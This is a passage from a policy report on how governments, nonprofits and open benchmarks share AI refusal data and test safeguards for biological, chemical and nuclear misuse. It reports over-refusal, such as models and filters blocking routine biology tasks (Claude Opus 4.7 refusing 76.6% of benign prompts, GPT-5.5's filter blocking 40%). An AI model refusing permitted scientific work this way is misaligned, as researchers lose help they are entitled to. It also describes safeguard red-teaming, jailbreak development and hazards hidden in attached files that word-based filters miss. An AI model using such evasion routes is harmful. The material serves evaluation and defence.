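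This is a transfer of refusal data from a government to a company, but a narrow one. A report on a weakness in OpenAI's monitoring helps OpenAI but may be of little use to Google, whose safeguards work differently. Such a report also doesn't directly reduce over-refusal, and training on attacks alone could make over-refusal worse.

According to OpenAI, UK AISI concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger, and that an attacker would now set off many warnings while developing a universal jailbreak. Neither organisation published success rates from before and after. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both companies gave it non-public tools and details of their safeguards, but leaves the companies to report the findings. Tests by an outsider with every opportunity to find faults are better evidence than a company's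 own assurance, but the public still learns the results from the company being tested.

Anthropic gives a similar account. It let CAISI and UK AISI test several versions of its classifiers before and after release, and says one finding led it to redesign the classifiers' structure. Those classifiers cover chemical as well as biological weapons, so the testers presumably asked chemical questions too. The companies say little else about chemistry. OpenAI says CAISI has evaluated its models in "chemical-biological" subjects for more than a year, but OpenAI gives no chemical example. Microsoft has since made its own agreement with UK AISI, as Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* reported in May 2026.

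The American and British institutes also work with each other. The US institute planned from the start to collaborate closely with its British counterpart on its feedback to Anthropic and OpenAI, and NIST later said that CAISI's 2025 research with the two companies was done in partnership with UK AISI. CAISI's briefing lists UK AISI among the bodies with which it has a memorandum. Two institutes that test the same model together would find it awkward to keep their prompts from each other, so they have probably shared some, though neither has said so. Britain and the United States already share intelligence closely, which makes them the easiest pair of countries for such an exchange.

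### How nuclear expertise became a classifier

The NNSA, which looks after the US nuclear stockpile, began testing Anthropic's models in April 2024. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The agency's experts could ask the model any question in that environment, but Anthropic could not build a safeguard from questions its staff were not allowed to read.

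The agency avoided this problem with a shareable list of risk indicators that separate conversations suggesting weapons development from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. For example, a hypothetical indicator might mark a request for the exact dimensions of [COMPONENT Y] as concerning and a question about who invented it as harmless. A company can use such a rule without being told why the dimensions matter.

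Anthropic's policy and safeguards staff then built the indicators into a classifier that labels conversations as they happen. To test it, they needed conversations that both sides could see. The NNSA could not release its classified material and Anthropic had to protect its users' privacy, so the company generated artificial prompts from the agency's examples. NNSA experts compared the classifier's scores on these prompts with the expected labels, and Anthropic adjusted the classifier in response and repeated the cycle.

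The classifier's 94.8% detection rate and lack of false alarms came from a fairly easy test. Anthropic says it used the artificial prompts to check the classifier, but Axios reported that the company also used them for training. If Axios is right, some of the test prompts may have been in the training data. Even on Anthropic's account, each round of corrections fitted the classifier more closely to prompts that all came from the same source.

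Anthropic then ran the classifier on a portion of real traffic. It caught some deliberately concerning prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly classified the false alarms about Middle East news as harmless. Anthropic gave no error rates for this stage. Dangerous conversations that a classifier misses are hard to count because they go unnoticed.

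Anthropic planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum so that any developer could build a similar safeguard "in partnership with NNSA". Under this plan, the Forum could pass on the method, but a second company would still go to the agency for the expertise. Outsiders can't tell whether another company has built such a classifier.

### What would carry over to biology and chemistry

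The procedure would transfer well. Experts could test a model in a secure setting, write indicators that uncleared staff may read, and check a company's artificial prompts without seeing its users' conversations. But the results would probably be worse, mainly because many more people have good reasons to ask about biology and chemistry.

Suppose that a classifier catches 94.8% of concerning conversations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If *q* is the fraction of conversations that are concerning, the fraction of its flags that are correct is

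0.948*q* / (0.948*q* + 0.01(1 − *q*))

Now imagine that each subject has 10 concerning conversations a day, among 10,000 about nuclear matters and 1,000,000 about biology. About 1 nuclear flag in 12 would be correct, which a team of reviewers could live with. In biology it would be about 1 in 1,000, with some 10,000 false alarms every day. To do as well in biology as in the nuclear case, the classifier would need a false-alarm rate of 0.01%. Showing with reasonable confidence that it had reached such a rate would take about 30,000 harmless test prompts without a single mistake. (The traffic figures and the 1% are invented, but any large difference in legitimate use has the same effect.)

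An agency is unlikely to have experts check 30,000 labels by hand. It could help more by supplying a few hundred difficult borderline prompts, with an explanation of each label, and leaving the company to measure everyday false alarms on its own traffic. The nuclear project needed little of this because few people ask detailed questions about nuclear weapons.

False alarms also do more harm when a classifier blocks answers. Anthropic was using the nuclear classifier to monitor traffic, so a mistaken flag mostly wasted a reviewer's time. Some of its classifiers for the most serious weapons risks block answers in real time, so a mistake can stop a scientist's work. Anthropic exempts some users from this blocking. The United States already registers laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens, so besides supplying prompts, an agency could help a company confirm that an applicant for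 an exemption works at one.

Single prompts may also be too little to judge biological misuse by. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, OpenAI concluded that making a biological weapon would take weeks or months of help from an AI system, so it looks for prolonged patterns of malicious use and for the steps at which help would be most dangerous. Indicators for that purpose would have to describe sequences of requests, each of which might look innocent. The artificial test cases would have to be long histories of requests, which are harder to write and label.

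The government's advantage in knowledge is probably also smaller for biology and chemistry than for nuclear weapons. US law treats much information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment it is produced, and one department is responsible for it. Most biology is published in open journals, and the treaty banning chemical weapons publicly lists the chemicals it controls. An agency could therefore write shareable indicators more easily, but a company would need them less. Governments still know better which steps have caused real weapons programmes to fail and what current groups are trying to do. National laboratories also have practical expertise. Los Alamos National Laboratory agreed in 2024 to work with OpenAI on measuring whether AI models could help non-experts create a biological threat. That project was meant to produce an evaluation, and turning its results into refusal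 examples would be a further step.

### Powers to demand data, and duties to keep it

A company can refuse a voluntary request or supply only what makes it look good. CAISI also has no permanent basis in law. Supporters can answer that companies share unprotected models and internal policies because they trust the agency not to use them in a prosecution. The Frontier Model Forum makes a similar argument about its own channel.

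The European Union's AI Act takes the opposite approach. Article 91 allows the European Commission, whose AI Office supervises the largest general-purpose models, to request a developer's technical documentation and any further information it needs to judge compliance. For models with "systemic risk", the documentation must describe how the developer fine-tuned the model and how it tested it, including any adversarial testing. A description of refusal training would normally be enough, but the power to request further information appears to cover the prompts themselves if the Office needed them. Under Article 92, the Office can also evaluate a model directly. A developer that refuses access or gives false information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for these enforcement powers.

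These powers let the Office collect refusal data but give it little scope to pass the data on. Article 78 requires officials to protect trade secrets and public security, request only data that is strictly necessary, and delete it once they no longer need it. The Commission may exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if it has adequate confidentiality arrangements with them. The Act does not require the Office to give one developer's examples to another, and the confidentiality rules would make that hard to justify without the owner's consent. The Office could more easily publish general guidance based on what it had learned.

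### Secrecy and political change in Washington

The claim that a government hub answers to the public is weaker if the public cannot see its rules. In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up classified benchmarks for the cyber capabilities of AI models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The government has published no criteria for the "trusted partners" who may use the models early. In August, Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House had finished the accompanying framework for testing models but had not released it. The framework was still unreleased on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing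 AI models remains hidden* (2026).

The order's benchmarks don't cover biology, but a biological hub designed the same way would have the same problem. If an agency labelled ordinary virology as dangerous, developers might follow its advice, and researchers would never learn why models refused their questions. The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres independently check the cyber standards and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. Both ideas would suit refusal data, because reviewers with clearance could dispute a label without publishing the prompt, and developers would at least know how to qualify as trusted partners.

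Political control is a harder problem. In April 2026, CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, lost the job after four days. White House officials had worried about his ties to Anthropic, his former employer, according to Tom's Hardware, citing the Washington Post. In March, the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company would not loosen its restrictions on autonomous weapons. Anthropic was therefore giving one part of the government its unprotected models while fighting another in court. A company in that position might reasonably hesitate to give the government a complete account of where its safeguards are weakest.

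By November the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and had no permanent head. It had also stopped publishing its research, according to an Associated Press report in La Nación, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings on subjects such as bioweapons to please the industry. Others think closeness to the president could increase the centre's current budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Trump has also created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, according to the Hindustan Times' October report *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence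 Force*. The force reports directly to him and his chief of staff.

This weakens the case for the US centre as a hub more than the case for government hubs in general. Members of Congress asked in August why the centre's public reports had stopped, and they have no comparable power over the Frontier Model Forum. But a developer deciding whether to share its refusal data has to consider who will control the agency in a few years, as well as who controls it now.

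### Companies without clearance or the right passport

A hub built on classified knowledge favours large domestic companies, which can pay for cleared staff and secure rooms that a start-up with 20 employees usually cannot afford. The nuclear project suggests that agencies can lower this barrier by writing their indicators at a lower classification level. Once the NNSA had done so, it could in principle have given its indicators to other American developers at little extra cost.

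Nationality is a harder obstacle to sharing. CAISI's aims include protecting American AI from adversaries and tracking competition with China. It tests Chinese models such as DeepSeek's and publishes some of its findings, but it doesn't give their developers the confidential help that American companies get. This is reasonable, because a list of warning signs would also reveal to a rival state what American weapons experts worry about. However, someone whom an American model refuses can turn to a foreign one whose developer never received the list. An agency could reduce that risk by publishing the least sensitive indicators and sharing the rest only with companies it trusts, but it would first have to decide which were safe to publish.

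## The case for vetted access: datasets released on application

Under vetted access, the owner of a dataset describes it publicly and gives copies to applicants who can show they need it and will keep it safe. An applicant doesn't have to belong to the Frontier Model Forum or hold a security clearance. The best-documented example for refusal data is BioTIER, a set of biology prompts that the nonprofit SecureBio introduced in July 2026.

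### Need and trustworthiness instead of membership

A university group studying over-refusal and a start-up preparing its first model both need realistic test prompts, but the Forum's channel and a government hub built on classified knowledge would usually exclude them. Supporters of vetted access want the dataset's owner to assess what each applicant plans to do with the data and how likely the applicant is to misuse or lose it.

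Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security defends this middle position for pathogen data, the sequences and measurements that biological AI models are trained on. "Legitimate researchers should have access," she said in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), but she objected to anonymous, untraceable downloads. A dataset's owner then needs a way to recognise legitimate researchers. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) argues for identity checks, institutional affiliations and government certificates, because anyone can invent a reassuring story about themselves. That paper is about access to a model's answers, but dataset owners face the same problem.

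An independent owner can also supply companies that compete with one another, as SecureBio already does. *SecureBio AI* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) reports that SecureBio licenses tests to several leading developers and has given them training datasets and lists of dangerous topics to filter out of their models' training text. SecureBio also has a research contract with CAISI and takes part in one with the EU's AI Office. As with a government hub, rivals don't have to talk to each other, which should ease the antitrust worry.

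It is less clear whether an applicant's nationality matters. SecureBio, like CAISI, has tested Chinese models, but its published terms for BioTIER do not mention nationality. As an American nonprofit with a government contract, SecureBio might find it hard to approve a request from DeepSeek.

### How SecureBio built BioTIER

Fifteen specialists in fields such as virology, microbiology and biosecurity, each with a doctorate, wrote all 542 prompts by hand. Each prompt went through three rounds of expert review and needed unanimous approval. SecureBio then used language models to rate the approved prompts for detail, originality, practicality and the skill they implied. The specialists wrote more prompts to fill gaps in the collection and reviewed them the same way.

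Marshall and colleagues divide the prompts into three sets:

| Set | Prompts | Response to the public | Response to a verified researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | Refuse | Refuse |
| Biomedical dual-use research | 149 | Refuse | Answer, with oversight by the researcher's institution |
| Related Biology | 144 | Answer | Answer |

The Catastrophe Avoidance set covers narrow subjects such as evading biosecurity controls. Marshall and colleagues would also remove this material from training data, with an exception only for specially vetted people who check whether the removal worked. The dual-use set includes general methods for engineering viruses, which vaccine researchers use every day. The last set ranges from cell biology to the history of weapons treaties, and 60 of its 144 prompts are close to the boundary.

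The writers varied the tone, length and directness of the prompts, and left the organism out of some, so that a model cannot pass by reacting to alarming words. Prompts in the harmless set still tend to be shorter, less unusual and more conceptual than those in the other two sets. Marshall and colleagues attribute this mainly to the close-to-boundary prompts, which ask about risky subjects at a general level. The difference matters little for testing, but a model trained on the collection might learn to treat long, practical questions as dangerous.

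Three small language models grade the test by voting on whether each answer contains the substance requested in the prompt. This makes grading inexpensive and lets a developer with no biologists on its staff run the test.

### What the labels make possible

Each prompt's record lists its set, theme, the type and family of organism involved, and the apparent skill of the person asking, but contains no model answer. A further tag marks prompts about "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that governments regulate most closely.

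Suppose a prompt asks for help with a failed experiment on [PATHOGEN X]. Its record places the prompt in the dual-use set, under a theme such as growing viruses, and tags X as a select agent. A developer could adopt the rule "answer dual-use questions for verified researchers unless they concern a select agent" and use the labels to measure how often its model follows that rule. The skill rating would show whether the model catches clumsy requests but misses expert ones.

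Marshall and colleagues suggest using the tag in roughly this way. Of the 149 dual-use prompts, 92 carry the tag, so a verified researcher would get answers to only 57, or 38%. That share reflects how SecureBio chose its prompts, not what scientists usually ask, but it shows that a second restriction can block most of the answers the first would have allowed.

These labels govern what a model tells its users. SecureBio could also use them to decide who gets which parts of the dataset, for instance by giving the 144 harmless prompts to many applicants and the other 398 to only a few. It hasn't announced any such division.

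### What applicants must show and promise

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* offers the prompts to AI developers and "verified biosecurity researchers" who apply by email. Marshall and colleagues describe slightly different terms, inviting requests for "legitimate model evaluation" and promising the data behind their paper to organisations with a track record in AI safety research. A new company could qualify as a developer but would have no track record. SecureBio has not published what counts as verification, how long a decision takes or whether rejected applicants can appeal.

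SecureBio has not published the promises it asks of BioTIER applicants either, but an earlier form gives some idea of them. SecureBio used that form for a collection of biology papers on which researchers test "unlearning", the removal of dangerous knowledge from a trained model. Applicants give their name, their affiliations (or "N/A" if they have none) and a list of everyone who may see the data. Academics also name the head of their laboratory. All applicants agree not to pass the data to anyone else without permission. SecureBio asks them to email if the data hasn't arrived within 24 hours, which suggests that it checks applications only lightly. It may well be stricter with BioTIER, whose prompts are more sensitive than published papers.

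The terms are also vague about training. SecureBio offers BioTIER for evaluation, which implies that recipients may test their models on it but not train on it, yet the published terms don't explicitly ban training. It is even less clear whether a developer may use BioTIER to find a weakness and then train on similar synthetic prompts, because SecureBio has no public rule on this. The Forum's members may do so with what they receive from each other.

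SecureBio can detect some training on the test by using prompts it hasn't shared. In an invented example, if a model refuses 95% of the shared dangerous prompts but only 75% of comparable unshared ones, its developer has probably trained on the shared prompts. With 50 unshared prompts, chance could easily move the 75% figure by 6 percentage points in either direction, so a 20-point gap would be good evidence of training, but a 5-point gap would not. SecureBio doesn't say how many prompts it holds back. A developer that openly wants training examples can try to buy them from SecureBio, which has separately supplied training datasets to several companies.

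### Two related datasets that measure ability

The Forum's AI Safety Fund paid for two other biology datasets, the Virology Capabilities Test and the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark. Both measure how much a model could help someone, so a developer cannot use the scores to find out whether its model refuses the right requests.

The virology test contains 322 questions about laboratory work that has gone wrong, and 221 of them include an image. In SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match their own expertise. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o3, scored 43.8% on the whole test. SecureBio left out a small amount of material that it judged too hazardous even for a restricted test.

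The bacterial benchmark has 1,010 open-ended prompts about the steps of an attack. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of the benchmark on one openly available model. Fifteen specialists rated the answers for accuracy, completeness and danger, and about 10% crossed a cautious threshold on all three. The team kept refusals low so that it would have answers to grade. It used the remaining refusals, about 8%, only to weight the overall risk score.

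| | BioTIER | Virology Capabilities Test | Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measures | Refusal | Skill at solving laboratory problems | How useful answers would be to an attacker |
| Prompts | 542 | 322 | 1,010 |
| Supplies correct answers | No | Yes | No |
| Who may have it | AI developers and verified biosecurity researchers | Safety teams, regulators, and academics working on AI and biology | Not settled as of December 2025 |

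The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes access to the two funded datasets. It says the bacterial set will be released once a review of its information hazards is complete, but no access terms appear to have followed. The Forum's fund paid for the virology test, and academics may apply for access to it, so companies that prefer to share their own data only within a small group evidently accept vetted access for some material.

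The bacterial benchmark comes in three versions: one names the bacteria and places, another replaces the names of the bacteria with "[Bacteria X]", and the third replaces the place names too. An owner of refusal data could similarly circulate a version with placeholders and let each approved recipient fill in the names on its own computers, which would avoid the main drawback of redacted training examples.

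Ackerman and colleagues also argue that withholding the answers protects the benchmark, because nobody can train a model on answers that aren't available. This argument works for tests of ability but not for refusal tests, because the desired response to a dangerous prompt is to decline, and anyone who has the prompt can supply that response.

### The gap in chemistry

Neither SecureBio nor the Forum has announced a comparable dataset for chemical weapons. SecureBio lists chemical, radiological and nuclear prompts among its plans, and Marshall and colleagues say only that their three-set structure "may generalize" to those areas. BioTIER does include at least four prompts about ricin and saxitoxin, natural poisons that the Chemical Weapons Convention also controls. A private set may exist elsewhere, but a small developer that wants to test chemical refusals has no obvious place to apply.

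The structure would probably carry over well to chemistry, which also has a small core of dangerous knowledge surrounded by ordinary industrial and medical knowledge. But chemists would have to write new prompts and argue again about where each one belongs.

### Graded controls for pathogen data

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke, Pannu and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal for vetted access to biological data. The proposal would sort newly created pathogen data into five levels, based on how much the data could help an AI model learn dangerous abilities, with tighter controls at each higher level.

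| Level | Kind of data | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | None, or optional monitoring |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and fungi | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
| 2 | Traits of viruses that could cause animal pandemics | Accredited identity, hardware keys and watermarks |
| 3 | Traits of viruses that infect humans | Approval of each use, in a secure computing environment |
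| 4 | Variants more dangerous than natural strains | Screening of users in advance, in a secure computing environment |

The levels don't suit prompts, because a question without an answer teaches a model much less biology than a virus sequence can. An owner of refusal data would therefore need a separate scale, which could start from BioTIER's three sets.

The proposal's rules for running the system transfer more easily to refusal data. Bloomfield and colleagues want a guaranteed time limit for decisions, a right of appeal to an independent body, and a neutral arbiter that neither funds nor opposes the researchers. They would apply the same rules to private companies as to government-funded laboratories. None of these rules depends on the data being biological. The proposal would also lift restrictions on data about a pathogen causing a serious outbreak. For refusal data, the equivalent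 would be to relabel prompts quickly when doctors suddenly need answers about [PATHOGEN X].

Limiting the rules to new data suits prompts even better than pathogen data. Many virus sequences are already public and nobody can recall them, whereas a new prompt isn't public until its owner releases it.

Access logs and watermarks (hidden marks that identify each copy) would be easy technical controls to adopt. An owner could write ten of the prompts in two equivalent wordings each and give every recipient a different combination. This allows 2¹⁰, or 1,024, distinct copies, so the owner could trace a leaked file to its recipient. However, a careful leaker could paraphrase the prompts, and Bloomfield and colleagues warn that a good watermark must also be hard to forge, or someone could frame an innocent recipient.

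They also want classifications so clear that different officials would reach the same result, but this rule is harder to meet. Marshall and colleagues concede that their own sorting involves subjective judgement about risk, even with three experts agreeing on each prompt. Refusal data exists largely because the boundary is disputed, so an appeal process would matter more here than an exact rulebook.

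### Who vets the vetters

A private owner that decides alone who gets sensitive data can be too generous, too suspicious or inconsistent. *Know Your Scientist* (2026), which adapts the identity checks that banks perform on their customers, proposes moving much of the vetting to research institutions. A university would vouch for its staff, which would spread the work and give the owner an institution to hold responsible for the vetting.

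But a university wants its own scientists to have the data. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise American research oversight for this reason, saying it leaves too many decisions to local committees that aren't objective enough about their colleagues' work. Institutional vouching also does little to help an independent researcher, or a good laboratory at a university the data's owner has never heard of.

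NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) treats equity as one aim of a vetting system. It covers software tools rather than prompts, but the nonprofit's main demand, for "transparent, defensible, and consistent" criteria for deciding who is a legitimate user, applies to both. Published criteria would let a rejected applicant see whether the owner had followed its own rules. They would also help a dishonest applicant prepare, but checking claims with the applicant's institution is a better response to that risk than keeping the criteria secret. SecureBio could publish its criteria for BioTIER without revealing any prompts.

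### Shared credentials and leaked copies

Marshall and colleagues point out that an approved researcher can lend a password to a colleague, that an impostor can pose as an approved researcher, and that an identity check reveals who someone is but not what they intend. They are discussing access to a model's answers, where the company can at least watch an account and close it. A downloaded dataset is harder to control, because the owner can't take it back once a recipient has copied the file.

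Vetting has to make up for the larger number of recipients. If six companies each have a 1% yearly chance of a leak, a hundred recipients would pose no more total risk only if each kept its own chance to about 0.06%, roughly a seventeenth of each company's. An application by email cannot establish that a recipient is that careful.

Supporters can reply that some leaks would do little harm. BioTIER's prompts come without answers, and Marshall and colleagues have already published nine of them, along with the full list of themes. A leak of the 144 prompts that models should answer would spoil part of the test but do little other damage. The reply is weaker for the 249 prompts that models should always refuse, because the whole list reveals more than any single question. This difference favours giving applicants only the set they need, since someone studying over-refusal has little use for the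 most dangerous prompts.

### Slow reviews and their cost

Vetting takes staff time, and delays can keep legitimate users from getting data when they need it. Biohub, a research organisation that restricts some uses of its biological models, warns in its *Request for Research Access* that approval may take up to 30 days. The US National Institutes of Health requires committee approval for access to much human genetic data. Bloomfield and colleagues report that these committees can take months, that scientists have called some decisions arbitrary, and that appeals are difficult or impossible. A developer with a release date in three weeks would probably skip a test that took a month to obtain.

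Time limits help only if the owner can afford enough reviewers. Secure computing environments cost even more, and Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to fund a shared one so that small laboratories can comply. A dataset of 542 prompts doesn't need that kind of environment. Its owner could approve known developers in a day and spend more time on applicants it doesn't know, although this would restore some of the advantage that large companies have elsewhere.

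### An owner that also sells evaluations

SecureBio decides who may use BioTIER, publishes a running comparison of how companies' models perform on it, and sells evaluations to some of those companies. Several AI firms helped fund BioTIER's development, and the Forum has given SecureBio grants for other work. An organisation in this position could be tempted to approve paying customers quickly, treat them leniently in public, or refuse access to a rival evaluator that wanted to check its work.

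There is no sign that SecureBio has done any of this. Marshall and colleagues state that funders had no role in the taxonomy, the prompts or the analysis, and did not see the manuscript before submission. The published scores are unflattering to several large developers. Philanthropic foundations also support the work, so SecureBio doesn't depend on any single company. Licence fees from the commercial work can also pay for reviewers and new prompts after a grant runs out.

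These replies deal with the test results better than with access. Outsiders can examine a published score, but they never learn of a request that SecureBio turned down or left unanswered. Bloomfield and colleagues propose that an arbiter with no financial tie to the applicants decide who gets access to pathogen data. A small nonprofit may not be able to afford a separate board, but it could let an outside panel hear appeals. It could also publish each year how many companies, academics and independent researchers applied, how many it approved and how long they waited.

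## The case for open release: public benchmarks and outside checking

Under open release, the owner of refusal data puts it online for anyone to download, without vetting. Two biology benchmarks from 2026 did this to different extents. RefusalBench published nearly all its prompts, and BioSecBench-Refusal published two of its 107 tasks.

### Why supporters want the prompts in public

When a developer reports that its model refused 95% of dangerous requests on a private test, the model may refuse reliably or the test may be easy. Only someone with the same prompts can find out which. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University makes this argument for safety research in general and calls for researchers to release their datasets and testing code. He looked through ten papers on AI alignment for any independent check of the main claim,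 such as a replication or an outside audit, and found none. His margin of error puts the true share of papers with such a check below about 28%, though the sample was small and he judged the papers by himself.

*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reports a broader argument from a 2024 meeting of more than 45 researchers and practitioners, including Sayash Kapoor and Deb Raji. The group held that openness makes AI safer by allowing independent scrutiny and letting many people work on fixes. The paper cites cybersecurity, where defenders gain more from public tools than attackers do, since attackers often get the tools anyway. The comparison only partly fits biology, where the danger may be the information itself rather than a flaw that a developer can fix.

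Open release also prevents any one firm from controlling access to the tests. Bansal and Maini (2025), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, warn that firms running private tests often do business with the companies they test, and that a firm's experts may prefer the answers of models trained on the firm's own data. SecureBio, which has supplied training data to several companies and compares their models, would find it hard to disprove such a bias without showing outsiders its prompts.

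The bioengineer Patrick Boyle says in LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* that his "daily experience is one of frustration" when working with leading models. Working biologists can often tell that a refused request is routine when a company's policy staff cannot, but they need to see the test prompts to point out wrong labels.

### RefusalBench: the same task at three levels of risk

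Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, wrote 141 prompts about designing proteins on a computer, arranged in 47 groups of three. Each group repeats one task, such as planning a protein that binds tightly to a target, and changes the target:

- In the benign version, it is a human protein with no biosecurity flag.
- In the borderline version, it comes from a pathogen that laboratories handle under high containment or that the World Health Organization lists as a priority.
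- In the dual-use version, it is a toxin or comes from one of the most tightly regulated pathogens.

Since the task stays the same, a difference in refusals within a group should come from the target.

The team put each prompt to 19 models five times, and other language models judged the answers. Strict refusal rates ran from 0.1% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. To see whether a model refuses the right prompts, Weidener and colleagues use Youden's *J*, a measure from medical testing:

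*J* = (share of dual-use prompts refused) − (share of benign prompts refused)

A model scores 0 if it refuses everything or refuses nothing. A separate set contains 15 explicit requests for harmful results, all of which a well-behaved model should refuse.

| Model | Benign prompts refused | Dual-use prompts refused | *J* | Openly harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.787 | 100% |
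| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 0.667 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 0.234 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.132 | 96.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.038 | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.004 | 1.3% |

Kimi refuses the most prompts and barely distinguishes among them. Comparing the two Claude models shows why a fixed public test is useful. Opus 4.7 consistently refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had mostly answered, and 21 of them were benign. The change brought no added refusals of dual-use prompts, because Opus 4.6 already refused all of them. A reader could not easily have learned this from company reports. OpenAI, for example, warns that scores from its earlier reports are generally not comparable with new ones, because its datasets and grading methods change.

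The ranking depends heavily on what counts as a correct refusal. Weidener and colleagues label prompts by target, so refusing a request for a protein that binds a toxin raises a model's *J*, even though that protein could be the start of an antidote. Under BioTIER, SecureBio's gated set, models should answer many dual-use research requests from verified scientists. Gemini scores poorly on *J* but refused nearly all the openly harmful prompts, so it may simply have a higher threshold for refusing. Grok ranks first whichever set the dangerous prompts come from.

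Open release also lets readers find mistakes in the benchmark. The paper defines strict refusal in three ways. Under one definition, which counts direct and indirect refusals, GPT-5.4 Mini refused 42.1% of dual-use prompts. Under another, which counts direct refusals and empty or off-topic answers, the figure would be 31.0%. Because the result tables and code are public, readers can recalculate the scores under whichever definition they think is right.

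### BioSecBench-Refusal: hazards hidden in the data

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out multi-step work. Fourteen specialists wrote its 107 tasks. Sixty-one are routine analyses adapted from published papers, such as designing a molecule that binds a snake-venom toxin, as antivenom researchers do. The other 46 are invented requests that read like ordinary research but conceal a hazard, usually in an attached file, where an agent that reads only the text of the request will miss it.

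The team tested 16 combinations of model and agent software, running every task three times. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on tasks with a concealed hazard. Nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones. Most refusals came from the companies' filters before the agent had examined any biology. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of routine tasks, and the model itself declined only another 4%.

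Part of this result comes from the benchmark's design. The specialists avoided obvious warning words in the hazardous tasks, while the routine tasks often contain terms like "pathogen", so a filter that responds to words would refuse more of the routine ones. The benchmark is good evidence that filters respond to words and miss hazards in files, but weaker evidence of how often scientists encounter refusals in ordinary work.

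Wintermute and colleagues also asked agents to judge whether a task was acceptable instead of doing it. GPT-5.5 and Grok then correctly refused between 14.5% and 19.6% of the hazardous tasks, up from 13%. But in one set-up GPT-5.5 also refused 20% of the routine tasks, so the extra caution was not limited to hazardous tasks. The filters had blocked so many runs that the team calls these estimates preliminary.

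| | RefusalBench | BioSecBench-Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Published | All 141 main prompts, the code, the judging rules and the result tables | Two example tasks with their labels, the overall results and an online viewer for results and agent runs |
| Held back | The text of the 15 openly harmful prompts and the models' answers to them | The other 105 tasks |

Both benchmarks come from people who use these models for biology and so have an interest in showing that refusals are excessive. RefusalBench's benign prompts are public, so anyone can check whether that interest influenced their selection. BioSecBench-Refusal published only one of its 61 routine tasks, and readers have to trust that the other 60 are as reasonable.

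### What a developer's own report lets readers check

For most models, outsiders depend on the report the developer publishes at release. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. Under it, a report should include, among other things, a sample question, the grading method, the safeguards active during the test and the scores of human experts. The standard covers tests of what a model can do, but the same questions apply to claims about refusals.

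*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were each met fully or in part by at least one report, and the other seven were met by none.

Readers can usually find the scores and some details of the test, but the missing details can change what the scores mean. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a version of SecureBio's virology test that asks for a single right answer. When SecureBio ran the harder version, which asks for every right answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the newer model had improved. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human scores and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat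 experts on three of the six tests and may have matched them on the rest. Both corrections relied on results that others had published.

No report included a sample question, a full account of how testers had prompted and equipped the model, or a statement of which results would have changed the developer's conclusion. Anthropic described one private test as 33 questions about biological weapons knowledge. A reader cannot tell whether those questions cover textbook facts or planning. If the test measured refusals, the reader also cannot tell whether a model should refuse those questions.

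Even an incomplete report can reveal a gap in a developer's testing. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers disclose and notes that Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 concentrated on biology and included no evaluations for chemical risk.

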